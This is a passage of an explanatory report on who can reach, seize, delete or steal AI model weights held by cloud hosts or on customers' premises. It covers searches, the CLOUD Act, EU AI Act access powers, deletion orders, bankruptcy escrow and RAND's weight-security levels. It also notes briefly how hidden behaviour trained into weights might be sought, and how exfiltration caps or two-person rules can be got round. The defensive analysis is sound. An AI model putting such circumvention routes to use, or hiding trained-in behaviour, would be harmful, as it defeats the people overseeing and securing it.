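- **Administrators.** A list of the organisations whose staff or software can stop the model, replace it or change its settings. For OpenAI, the list should cover the safety systems as well as the model.
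- **Connections.** A record of every link between the system and the outside, with a test in which someone cuts them all and restarts the model. If it starts and answers normally, it doesn't depend on the supplier's servers.
- **Keys.** The name of whoever holds the decryption key for the stored weights. Anthropic swore that it can't shut Claude Gov down, which ought to mean that it can't refuse a key at restart, but the court's account of the technology doesn't discuss keys.
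- **Versions.** A fingerprint of the weights that the testers approved and another of the weights now running. If they match, nobody has swapped the model.
- **Blocking.** A statement of whether the safety system can refuse a request or only record it, and who has to approve a change to its rules.

The restart test would be especially useful because it doesn't rely on anyone's word. The department could also have run it with little effort before accusing Anthropic of being able to switch Claude off.

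None of these checks would reveal what a developer had trained into the weights. To measure open refusals, the department could publish how often each model declines the kinds of task it is meant to do, and Anthropic could disclose whether it trained Claude Gov to refuse the two disputed uses. To look for hidden behaviour, testers would need the training data, earlier checkpoints and enough time to search for prompts that make the model act strangely, and they still couldn't prove they had found every one. A customer that can't accept this uncertainty could compare answers from models by different developers, or keep a person in charge of any decision where a bad answer could kill someone.

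## Can courts and governments reach the weights through the host?

A prosecutor can seek a copy of an AI model from the company that hosts it, without asking the developer that trained it. Police can search the data centre where the model runs, and a court can order the host to hand over the files. The developer might hear about it only afterwards. The authorities may get a working model or only encrypted data, depending on what the host has.

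The main legal routes to the weights target different people:

| Route | Whom it addresses | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Search warrant for a building | Whoever runs the site | Machines, or copies that agents make on the spot |
| Order to a provider to disclose data | A cloud or communications company | Files that the company has or controls |
| Civil discovery | Both sides in a lawsuit, and outsiders by subpoena | Copies, or inspection under supervision |
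| Access decision under the EU's AI Act | The model's provider, normally its developer | Access for testing, which can include the weights |
| Deletion order | The company that broke the law | Destruction of the model |
| Insolvency proceedings | The failed company and its creditors | A sale of the rights, or continued use under a licence |

Defence procurement law, which the Department of War used against Anthropic, isn't on the list because it lets the department refuse a product but doesn't give the department a copy of the weights.

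### When agents take the machines

The U.S. government's *Response of the United States to Emergency Motion for Protective Order* (2012) explains that the recipient of a search warrant has to give agents physical access, and the agents then find and collect the data, whereas the recipient of a subpoena has to collect the data and produce it. Agents with a warrant therefore don't need the host's help, but they may not know which machine holds the data.

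On 21 June 2011, the FBI raided a data centre in Reston, Virginia, where the small Swiss company DigitalOne rented space for its servers. DigitalOne's chief executive told the Los Angeles Times (*FBI raid of DigitalOne Web hosting firm knocks out sites*, 2011) that the agents were interested in one client but also took dozens of other customers' servers. By his count, at least 120 companies lost their websites, which were still offline 35 hours later. In *F.B.I. Seizes Web Servers, Knocking Sites Offline*, Kopytoff (2011) reported the chief executive's claim that DigitalOne had identified the right servers for the agents, who took whole racks anyway. The FBI didn't comment, so this account comes from the host.

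Marco Arment, a DigitalOne customer who ran the reading app Instapaper, first wrote that the FBI had nearly all of his data, but soon had to correct this. According to Daring Fireball's *The FBI Confiscated an Instapaper Server in an Unrelated Raid* (2011), DigitalOne told him a few days later that the agents had taken one enclosure of 16 thin servers, including his, but had left behind the enclosure that held his drives. The loss of 16 servers could still have brought down 120 companies, because most of DigitalOne's customers were themselves hosts with many smaller customers.

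The FBI held the bookmarking site Pinboard's data for about a day. Pinboard's *FAQ About The Recent FBI Raid* (2011) says the agents took its main database server, which contained a full copy of the database and the site's source code. Pinboard was offline for several hours and ran with reduced features for about four days. It recovered because it had an up-to-date copy on a second server. It warned users to assume that the FBI could easily crack their stored passwords, since the site had protected them with a weak method.

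Agents who took an AI server in the same way would probably get less from it. The decrypted weights are in the chips' memory, which loses its contents soon after the power is cut, and the stored files may be on other machines, as Instapaper's were. If those files are encrypted, the agents would also need a key. Customers using the seized machine would lose service unless the host had spare capacity. A large cloud usually has some, but a small host with a few racks of AI chips might not.

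### Five years of argument over Megaupload's servers

In January 2012, the US charged the operators of Megaupload, a file-storage service, with criminal copyright infringement. Megaupload had rented 1,103 servers from Carpathia Hosting, nearly 570 of them in one data centre in Ashburn, Virginia. The servers held about 25 petabytes of data, roughly 12,500 times the size of a trillion-weight model at two bytes per weight.

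US agents searched the Ashburn site on 19 January. They copied all the data on some servers and selected data from others, but didn't remove the machines. Eight days later the government announced that it had finished and that the servers were back under Carpathia's control. Police in Canada took the servers from a site in Toronto and hadn't returned them two months later.

The search left Carpathia with machines it couldn't use and data it couldn't read. According to Carpathia Hosting's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Emergency Motion for Protective Order* (2012), the company owned the hardware but had no way to log in, so all it could do with the data was delete it. That was its normal practice when a customer stopped paying. This time it held back, because several parties had made conflicting demands:

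- Megaupload wanted the servers so that it could defend itself and return its customers' files.
- The government wanted nothing more from the servers, but objected to Megaupload having them.
- The Motion Picture Association of America wanted the data kept for possible lawsuits, and also objected to giving it to Megaupload.
- The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, wanted users to get their lawful files back.

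Carpathia said keeping the servers running cost over $9,000 a day, or close to half a million dollars by the time it went to court in March. It then moved them to a building of its own. The move cost $65,000, plus what Carpathia called an "allocated lease cost" of over $37,000 a month. The government doubted that this monthly figure was real spending, since the space would otherwise have been empty.

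In April 2012 the judge told the parties to negotiate. QTS's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Renewed Motion for Protective Order* (2015) reports that they still had no agreement. By then QTS had bought Carpathia and inherited all 1,103 servers, which nobody had used in any litigation since 2012, and storage cost about $5,760 a month. By 2017 some of the drives were failing. TorrentFreak (2017) reports that the judge allowed their repair but barred everyone, including Megaupload, from opening the files afterwards.

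Kyle Goodwin, who filmed high-school sports in Ohio, had stored his videos on Megaupload. In his *Brief of Kyle Goodwin in Support of His Motion*, he asked the court to return his property, which he had been without for more than four months. The government replied that Megaupload had warned users not to keep their only copy of anything there, and that Goodwin could sue Carpathia. According to FindLaw, QTS later refused to release his data without a court order or payment for the years of storage. In 2017, EFF and other lawyers asked an appeals court to make the trial judge rule on his request.

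A bank could end up in Goodwin's position if it kept its only copy of a fine-tuned model with a host that became involved in someone else's criminal case. A second copy with another host would have protected Goodwin better than any of his legal arguments did. Weights are cheap to preserve as evidence because they fit on a few ordinary drives. But if a court froze the AI server itself, the host would lose the use of a machine worth several hundred thousand dollars.

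### Microsoft's emails in Dublin

A host can also be ordered to find the files and hand them over, wherever they are stored. The US rule on data stored abroad comes from a dispute about email. In December 2013, in a drug investigation, a judge in New York issued a warrant to Microsoft for the contents of an email account. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States but refused to provide the emails, which were in a data centre in Dublin.

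Microsoft argued that a US warrant has no force in Ireland. The government answered that Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails from a computer in the United States. The trial court sided with the government and held Microsoft in contempt. In 2016 an appeals court reversed, reasoning that the invasion of privacy would happen in Dublin, where the emails were stored, and that Congress hadn't clearly meant the law to apply abroad.

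Congress changed the law while the case was before the Supreme Court. The Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* explains that the CLOUD Act of March 2018 amended the Stored Communications Act, the law behind the warrant, to cover data outside the United States. The government then obtained a new warrant under the amended law. In *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (2018), the Supreme Court dismissed the dispute as moot in April because the new warrant had replaced the old one, and it did not decide which side had been right.

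Under the U.S. Code's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, a provider must now disclose data within its "possession, custody, or control" whether the data is in the United States or abroad. A company that US courts can reach, American or not, therefore can't refuse solely because the data is stored in Frankfurt. Microsoft's testimony to the French Senate reflected this rule. The U.S. Department of Justice points out that providers often have offices and storage in many countries, so they may be subject to the laws of several at once.

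To get a warrant, prosecutors must convince a judge that the data probably contains evidence of a crime, so the law doesn't let a government collect the best models for its own use. Weights could be evidence if, for example, investigators suspected a developer of training the model on stolen trade secrets.

Other countries may forbid what a US court orders. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to guard non-personal data in the EU against foreign government access that would conflict with European law. Weights would often count as non-personal data, so an American host with a Frankfurt data centre could be penalised in Europe for obeying a US order and in the United States for refusing it. The CLOUD Act lets a provider ask the court to cancel an order in some such conflicts, but only if the other country has a special agreement with the United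 States, as Britain and Australia do. In other cases the provider would have to rely on the court's willingness to weigh foreign law.

### What a host controls

The Act doesn't define "possession, custody, or control". *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (2020) examines what the phrase might mean for cloud companies. US courts were already interpreting the phrase in civil cases, where they use two main tests. Under the stricter test, a company controls a file if it has a legal right to obtain it, while under the looser one, being able to obtain it in practice is enough.

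The choice between the legal-right and practical-ability tests could matter when a supplier's system runs on a customer's premises. Suppose a supplier installs its model in a Lyon hospital, and the hospital then adapts it to its own records. The supplier's licence gives it no right to the adapted weights, but its engineers can log in to update the server. A court using the legal-right test would probably find that the supplier doesn't control those weights, while one looking at practical ability might find that it does. The hospital would have a stronger argument that the supplier lacks control if the supplier had no login.

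Prosecutors who want an American developer's original model would rarely need to settle whether they can reach a copy stored abroad. Every copy of the weights contains the same numbers, so they can get one from the developer in the United States instead of from a server in Frankfurt. Emails stored in Dublin, by contrast, may exist nowhere else. The foreign-storage rule matters more for a version that one customer has fine-tuned, or for a European developer's model on an American company's cloud.

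### Do weights fall under the statute at all?

Congress wrote the Stored Communications Act in 1986 with messages and remote computing in mind. Security Boulevard's *Surveillance Sans Frontiers, Thanks to the Internet* (2018) asks what the CLOUD Act means for a law firm in Milan that keeps its documents on a cloud server. A developer that keeps its weights on one raises much the same question, since weights, like the firm's documents, are valuable business files that aren't messages.

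There is a good argument that the Stored Communications Act covers a rented cluster. The law defines an electronic communication broadly enough to include almost any transfer of data over a network, so uploading the weights probably counts. The Act also covers a "remote computing service", meaning a company that offers computer storage or processing to the public, as large cloud providers do for both businesses and individuals. On this reading, the developer is the cloud provider's customer, and its stored weights are contents that the government can obtain with a warrant.

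A marketplace copy is harder to fit into the statute. The rules for remote computing services cover material that a provider holds for a customer solely to store or process it on that customer's behalf. Amazon keeps its copy of Claude to sell the model's answers to other people, so Anthropic looks more like Amazon's supplier than its customer. The hospitals and banks that use Claude on Bedrock are customers, but they don't own the weights.

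It is also unclear whether the statute covers weights that a developer trains in the cloud, because nobody sent them to the provider in that form. The statute does extend to material that computers produce by processing what a customer sent, which may be enough to include them. No US court seems to have applied the statute to model weights.

A host that escaped the Stored Communications Act could still face other orders. Agents could search a data centre in Virginia under an ordinary warrant. Prosecutors could also subpoena the company, and US courts have long made companies produce their own business records from abroad. A subpoena might work especially well for a marketplace copy. Microsoft could say that it was only looking after somebody else's emails, but Amazon would struggle to say that it was only looking after a model it runs as part of its own business.

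Justice Department policy gives business customers some protection. In 2017 the department advised prosecutors to ask a company directly for data it keeps in a cloud, unless this would endanger the investigation. Prosecutors would therefore probably send the order to the developer if it is only a witness, but they might go to the host instead if they suspect the developer of a crime, because the developer could delete the files.

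### Weights as evidence in a lawsuit

In a US civil case, each side can demand files within the other's possession, custody or control. Either side can also subpoena a host that isn't a party to the case. The court has to protect nonparties from undue expense, a rule Carpathia relied on, and can restrict access to trade secrets. If the developer is a party, the judge has little reason to take the weights from the host rather than the developer.

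A judge would be unlikely to let one AI company have a copy of a rival's weights. In software cases, courts commonly let outside experts examine source code on a computer with no network connection and forbid them to share it with their client. The same arrangement could work for weights, although the computer would need far more expensive chips.

The weights often aren't the most useful evidence. A publisher that suspects a model of memorising its articles can't find them by reading billions of numbers. Its experts would learn more by prompting the model and searching the training data. The developer can allow both in an environment it controls, without handing over a copy of the weights.

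### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission can ask for access to weights without accusing anyone of a crime. Its powers over general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, took effect on 2 August 2026 and vary in severity.

The European Commission can start by asking a company for documents and information. If these aren't enough to judge whether the company is complying, or if a model may pose a serious risk across the EU, Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

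The AI Act mentions access through an API, the interface that customers' software uses, and through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but it doesn't mention weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that access may include the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and the ability to change the system's state while it runs. The Commission can ask for access to everything the company's own employees can reach. It can also make the company turn off logging so that the company can't watch what the evaluators do.

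The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, welcomed these powers in its comments on the draft. A developer resisting them might argue that the Commission had added something the Act left out. The Act's wording looks broad enough to defeat that argument, but the regulation has been in force only since 10 August, according to the institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

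The Commission could access the weights without taking a copy by sending experts to the developer's office to run tests on its machines. Its decision has to specify the technical means and conditions, and the access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation. The rules don't make the Commission a permanent holder of the weights, and they require the experts to keep business secrets confidential and maintain security measures throughout their appointment.

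Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can ask a company to reduce a serious risk revealed by an evaluation, restrict sales of the model or recall it. In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings.

All of these powers apply to the model's "provider", which in the AI Act means the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A hosting provider usually doesn't meet this definition. Amazon is the provider of the models it develops itself, but Anthropic is the provider of Claude, even when Claude runs in an account that only Amazon can enter. The European Commission's *Article 91*, on documents and information, also applies only to the provider or its representative.

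The Commission therefore can't use these articles to demand Claude's weights from Amazon. It would go to Anthropic, which has its own copy. This works well for questions about the weights but less well for questions about how Amazon runs them, because the filters and settings on Bedrock may differ from Anthropic's. The regulation requires the developer to remove technical obstacles to a proper evaluation, so Anthropic might have to negotiate with Amazon for access to its systems. It's unclear what would happen if Amazon refused.

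A recall may likewise fail to reach copies on customers' premises. The Commission can tell a developer to withdraw a model, but the developer may have no technical means of stopping a copy on a hospital's server. The developer could end the licence and ask the hospital to delete the files. For openly published weights, it could only stop offering the download.

The European Commission has requested information from AI companies, but there is no sign that it has yet demanded anyone's weights. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, including how companies protect their models from physical and human threats. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published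 summaries of their training data.

### Orders to delete a model

Some US orders require companies to destroy models. If a company trains a model on data it took unlawfully and then deletes only the data, it still benefits from that data through the weights. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, has therefore made several companies delete both the data and the models.

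In a 2021 settlement with the FTC, Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app, had to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts and any face-recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. The FTC had accused it of keeping those photos and misleading users about face recognition. The owner of Weight Watchers agreed to a similar term in 2022 over a diet app that had collected children's data without parental consent. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete images from its face-recognition system and the algorithms developed from them, and to tell other companies that had received them to do the same.

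The Rite Aid terms come closest to dealing with hosts. An order normally binds the company it names, which then has to track down its copies. A developer with weights on a rented cluster can delete them itself and ask the host to remove any backups, but it depends on the cloud company to delete a marketplace copy. A US court can also enforce an order against others who knowingly help to defy it, so a host that had seen the order would risk enforcement if it kept running the model.

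None of this proves that every copy is gone. An inspector can confirm that a particular server no longer contains the model, but has to rely on records and sworn statements to judge whether copies remain on undisclosed servers.

These cases involved small, specialised models, and the companies had agreed to settle. Deleting a leading language model would destroy something worth billions of dollars and cut off millions of users. The New York Times asked for such a deletion in its 2023 copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, under a law that lets courts order the destruction of infringing copies and the equipment used to make them. Authors who sued Anthropic over pirated books settled in 2025 for $1.5 billion. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files, but the settlement did not require it to delete its models. Money may be a more likely remedy than deletion when a model cost far more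 to build than the disputed data was worth.

### When the supplier goes bankrupt

A customer with a valid licence can lose its model if the developer goes bankrupt. In a US bankruptcy, the developer's rights in the weights become part of the property available to pay its creditors. The person managing the bankruptcy, often a trustee, can sell those rights to another company or "reject" burdensome contracts. Rejecting a contract means the developer stops performing it, and the customer is left with a claim for damages that it may never collect.

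Section 365(n) of the US Bankruptcy Code protects customers who license intellectual property from a company that goes bankrupt. If the trustee rejects the licence, the customer can choose to keep using what it licensed for the rest of the contract, as long as it keeps paying. The protection covers the version that existed when the bankruptcy began. It doesn't require anyone to repair the model, update it or supply the next one.

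The statute's definition of intellectual property includes trade secrets and copyrighted works. Secret weights probably qualify as trade secrets. Copyright is less certain to cover them, because software calculates the numbers and no person writes them. Other countries may protect licensees less. In Germany, for example, the insolvency administrator can generally choose whether to continue a contract, and licensees have no equivalent protection.

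A hospital with the weights on its own server, the key and a US licence would therefore be in a fairly strong position. A hospital that sends its questions to a hosted service may have only a contract for answers, with no licence to the weights. Even if section 365(n) applied, that hospital would have nothing to run, so its best hope would be a buyer that kept the service going.

An unpaid hosting bill could be the more urgent problem. Carpathia normally wiped a customer's servers when the customer stopped paying. In the US, a bankruptcy filing generally stops others from disposing of the failed company's property without the court's permission, which should protect the weights for a while. A developer that stopped paying without filing for bankruptcy wouldn't have that protection.

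The software industry usually handles this with escrow. The supplier leaves a copy of its product with a neutral agent, who releases it to the customer if, for example, the supplier closes down or fails to provide support for 30 days. For an AI model, the deposit would need to contain the weights (or the decryption key, if the customer already has the encrypted files), everything else needed to run them, any safety filters the customer relies on, and written permission to use it all after release.

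Someone should also load the deposit onto suitable machines and compare the deposited model's answers with the live model's. Otherwise the customer might not discover a missing file until it needed the model. The developer would have to make a new deposit with every new version.

Developers have reason to refuse, because an agent with a usable copy gives thieves another target. They might agree more readily if the customer kept the encrypted weights and the agent held only the key, or one share of a split key. A leak from the agent would then be useless to anyone who didn't also have the files. If the model ran under confidential computing and the developer's key service disappeared with the company, the agent would need its own way to check the machine's attestation before releasing the key, or permission to let the model run without that protection.

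Escrow makes most sense for a hospital or bank that already has the machines to run the released copy or has arranged for a hosting provider to run it. A school that pays a few hundred dollars a month for a chatbot would switch to another service instead.

### The same order in four arrangements

Suppose US prosecutors suspect a French developer of training a model on code stolen from an American company. The developer keeps its original weights in France and has no office in the United States. A US judge agrees that the weights are probably evidence and orders whoever runs one copy of the model, used by a hospital in Lyon, to hand over that copy's weights. The copy runs in an American cloud company's Frankfurt data centre in the first three arrangements and on the hospital's own server in the fourth.

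| Arrangement | Who receives the order | What they can hand over | Would it run? | Copies that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace copy in the cloud company's account | The cloud company | Working weights and probably the serving software | Yes, on suitable chips | The developer's original and the marketplace copy |
| Rented cluster, with keys only the developer can use | The cloud company | Encrypted files | No, without the developer's key | The developer's original and the running copy |
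| Confidential computing, with the developer's key service in France | The cloud company | Encrypted files and perhaps the attestation records | No, without the key | The developer's original and the running copy |
| The hospital's own server | The hospital, probably through French authorities | Working weights if its staff can read them, otherwise encrypted files | Only if the hospital can supply the key or a decrypted copy | The developer's original, and the hospital's unless police take the server |

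The marketplace copy is the easiest for prosecutors to get. The cloud company's systems have to decrypt the weights to serve customers, so the company can hardly claim that it has no access to a usable copy, though it might argue over which statute applies or point to European law. The hospital might notice no interruption, and the developer might never learn of the order if the judge also required secrecy.

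On the rented cluster, the cloud company has no key to the stored files, but the decrypted weights are in the memory of machines that it owns. Its engineers might be able to copy them from there, but it's unclear whether a judge could make them try. In 2016 the FBI asked a court to make Apple write software to help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in, which left open how much technical work a court can demand. The cloud company might also be able to decrypt the stored files if the "developer-held" key were in the company's own key service.

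Confidential computing is meant to block that kind of copying. Prosecutors could have the server seized with German help, but unplugging it would erase the decrypted weights, and the developer could refuse to allow a restart. The cheap physical attacks on this hardware work on a running machine, so investigators would have to carry one out in the data centre before anyone cut the power. A judge would probably find that harder to justify than an order to copy files.

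The CLOUD Act is of little use to American prosecutors seeking the hospital's own server, because the hospital isn't a cloud provider and has no business in the United States. They would have to ask France for help under a treaty between the two countries, and a French judge could refuse or limit the search to copying. If the police took the server, the hospital would lose its model until it got the machine back or started a backup. Holding its own copy would have kept the weights away from the American cloud company, but it would also mean that police seeking the weights would go to the hospital.

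If the developer were American, the prosecutors wouldn't need the host in any of the four cases. They would serve the developer, which has the original weights and every key it needs to read them, and leave the hospital's copy running.

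## Where are weights safer from theft?

Whether weights are safer in a large cloud or on-premise depends on who the thief is and how many other copies exist. A thief can go after whichever copy is easiest to reach. People who favour large clouds point out that a cloud company pays for guards, round-the-clock security staff and fast software updates that few hospitals could afford. People who favour on-premise AI answer that a hospital's server has only a few administrators, and that no stranger is renting the machine beside it.

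### Five levels of attacker

Most discussions of weight security use a scale from RAND's 2024 report. RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from cracking passwords to bribing staff. It defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker that a system at each level should be able to stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

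| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers | Access controls, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights only on servers, keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Fewer people with access, approval by several people for sensitive steps |
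| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups, which can run more than 100 a year | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

The measures for each level are the experts' estimate of the minimum needed. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

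The cloud is clearly safer against weak attackers. RAND notes that organisations gain a variety of protections just by using modern cloud providers. For example, when a small company moves its weights from an office computer to a major cloud, they are immediately stored in a guarded building.

Protecting weights from stronger attackers requires a setup less like an ordinary shared cloud. SL3 calls for dedicated devices to hold the weights, and SL5 calls for a network with no outside connection. SL3 is also the first level meant to stop insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. At a hospital with SL2 security, a technician could therefore steal the weights even if the system keeps out most opportunistic criminals.

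RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. A task force of security specialists wants to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is its first draft of the requirements, and it assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The weights would stay in "weight enclaves", isolated areas of an air-gapped network, and each enclave would have to fit inside one facility. Neither a hospital basement nor an ordinary cloud region comes close to this design. Even with this design, the task force isn't sure that private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

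### Where developers stand

Outside estimates put the leading developers around the middle of the scale. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, rates them as broadly equivalent to SL3. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, thought most were finishing SL2 or reaching SL3, but this was a personal estimate because developers don't publish their level. The speaker also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops.

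In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter internal standard called ASL-3. It reported using more than 100 security controls, mainly against sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. SL3 has roughly the same aim, though the two standards don't match exactly.

Many other developers have promised to keep unauthorised people away from their weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies, including the cloud companies Amazon and Microsoft, and lists this as a common element. But an outsider can't tell from a policy whether a researcher's laptop still has a copy of the weights, and no independent audit comparing the companies' weight security appears to be public.

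### Limiting how fast data can leave

Weights are much larger than the text a model produces, and a developer can use this difference against a thief. It can cap the speed at which data leaves the protected network. A terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so copying one terabyte of weights over the network takes:

- about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second (8,000 seconds)
- about 9.3 days at 10 megabits per second (800,000 seconds)
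- about 93 days at 1 megabit per second (8 million seconds)

A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each would take twice as long. The cap gives the security team days or weeks to notice a theft, though it doesn't make theft impossible.

Customers need little of this capacity. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so a user who receives 50 tokens a second, faster than most people read, needs 1,600 bits per second. One server with 1,000 such users would need 1.6 megabits per second before network overhead. Copying out a terabyte at that speed would take 58 days. A million simultaneous users would need 1.6 gigabits per second, which is enough to copy out a terabyte in 1.4 hours. A large service would therefore have to cap each server separately, because one limit for the whole building would be too loose. A hospital server with 200 simultaneous users could have a cap so low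 that copying out a terabyte would take more than nine months.

Anthropic introduced a preliminary form of these limits with ASL-3. Its systems can block suspicious traffic when unusual network use suggests that someone is copying weights. Anthropic expects to lower the limits over time until even a thief who controlled much of its systems would struggle to get a model out unnoticed. The work also required the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which helped it detect other problems.

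The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought the limits would be extremely useful and cause little inconvenience, while others thought they would do little except obstruct legitimate work. The experts may have disagreed partly because they had different kinds of work in mind. A chatbot sends out short pieces of text, but researchers who train one model across several data centres have to move enormous files between them.

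A network limit doesn't stop someone from walking out with a drive, and encrypting the drive helps only if the thief can't get the key. Thiergart and colleagues deliberately accept this risk in their draft, which would have staff use encrypted drives for transfers that exceed the limit. That could be safe at a site that searches staff and keeps the keys from those who handle the drives. But at a small hospital, the technician who can take the drive may also be able to decrypt it.

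### Requiring two people

Under two-person authorisation, one employee requests access to the weights and another has to approve it, so nobody can open them alone. Anthropic uses this rule for its weights, and the draft SL5 standard would also require two people to be present in the most sensitive rooms. The secured interfaces that Shah and colleagues recommend have a similar purpose.

The rule stops a single dishonest employee, or an outsider who has stolen one employee's login, but not two employees who work together. It may also fail against an administrator who can change the software that requires the second approval. The rule also needs enough staff. A hospital with three administrators will sometimes have only one on duty, and if the server fails at night, that person will want a way around the rule.

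RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on reducing the number to the low tens, while others considered such a drastic cut unnecessary or impractical. If the first group is right, a hospital's small staff helps protect its own copy, but the developer's employees can still reach the original.

### The cloud company's own staff

Renting machines from a cloud company means that people the developer didn't hire may be able to reach the model weights. Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably breaking its own security policy for this reason. The policy then in force promised strong protection against "corporate espionage teams", but he thought a senior executive at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could give such a team physical access to the machines running Claude.

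Jason Clinton, one of Anthropic's security chiefs, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in its cloud environments too. A colleague said instead that the policy excluded "sophisticated insiders", which he thought included people at a cloud company with access to the relevant systems. Habryka objected that most readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own employees. He estimated that the broader definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while readers would have expected 50 to 100. The colleague doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights. Habryka replied that what matters is whether someone can reach the machine, with or without permission.

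Neither side thought such a theft likely. Habryka guessed there was about a 6% chance that one of the three companies would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year. The threat of criminal charges probably deters a cloud company better than it deters a single technician in debt. Clouds are also hard to compare with private servers because outsiders don't know how many cloud employees could reach a given copy, or what would stop them.

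### Cloud and premises compared

The table compares typical arrangements. Its entries are reasoned judgements, since nobody seems to have measured these differences side by side.

| Source of exposure | Large shared cloud | Dedicated servers in a provider's building | Customer's premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | Often many, in several regions | Usually few for each customer | Few for each customer, but every customer adds a site |
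| Administrators | Staff of the provider and whoever runs the model, in unknown numbers | Much the same, perhaps with the customer's staff | A small team that the developer didn't hire |
| Neighbouring customers | Yes, with software keeping them apart | Not on the same machine, but perhaps on the same network | None |
| Physical access | Provider's technicians, behind guards and locked doors | Provider's technicians, with similar protection | Customer's staff and anyone they let in |
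| Speed of patching | Usually fast, with a full-time team | Fast for the building's systems, variable for the customer's software | Varies widely, and often slow without a network connection |
| Quality of logs | Usually detailed, though the provider controls some of them | Split between provider and customer | Varies widely, and an administrator may be able to erase them |

Jain and colleagues point out that during training the weights keep changing and stay on a few closely managed clusters. To serve the finished model to the public, the developer then puts identical copies on rented machines in many places. Experiments have shown that other users of shared hardware can sometimes access the memory that holds these copies. They did not measure how often criminals do this.

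Slow patching has contributed to break-ins, including one RAND cites at LastPass, which stores people's passwords. The breach began on an employee's personal computer, through a flaw that could have been patched more than two years earlier. A well-run cloud would have helped little, because the attacker started on a machine outside it. RAND also cites serious breaches at Google and Microsoft, which run two of the largest clouds, and in Iran's nuclear programme, which had isolated important equipment from the internet.

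A developer also has to consider the number of sites. Suppose it installs its model at 100 hospitals, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing the weights. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one hospital loses them is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The figures are invented, but they show why a developer may refuse on-premise customers even if each one is careful. The developer normally keeps its cloud copies too, so the hospitals' servers add to its existing risk. Encrypting the files and using confidential computing would reduce the 1%, but these protections are weak against a determined customer who can physically tamper with the hardware.

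The comparison changes for a model that the hospital trained on its own records, because only the hospital's copies matter. If it has a competent security team, keeping one well-guarded copy in the building could be safer than trusting a cloud company's staff and neighbouring customers. But the cloud is probably safer if the hospital's IT department is two people who are months behind on updates.

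### What thieves have taken

The documented leaks of weights so far came from people who had received a copy. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within days someone posted them on a file-sharing network. In January 2024 a Mistral model appeared online without permission. Mistral's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. These are the two cases in RAND's count of irreversible leaks.

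Both cases support the worry about handing weights to outsiders. But they are weak evidence about guarded on-premise servers, because Meta and Mistral had not used hardware to stop recipients from reading and copying the files they were given.

Other known thefts involved information about AI systems, not weights. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system, an incident that *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists among developers' security lapses. The hacker reportedly took details of the company's technology from employees' discussions but didn't reach the systems that held its models. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and data-centre software from the company's network to his personal cloud account.

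Ding was an employee with legitimate access to Google's network, so stronger defences around the data centre wouldn't have stopped him. Some secrets of this kind can be passed on without copying a file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a short conversation or a glance at a screen can be enough.

No confirmed theft of a leading developer's unpublished weights from a large cloud appears to be publicly known. This is mildly reassuring at best, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

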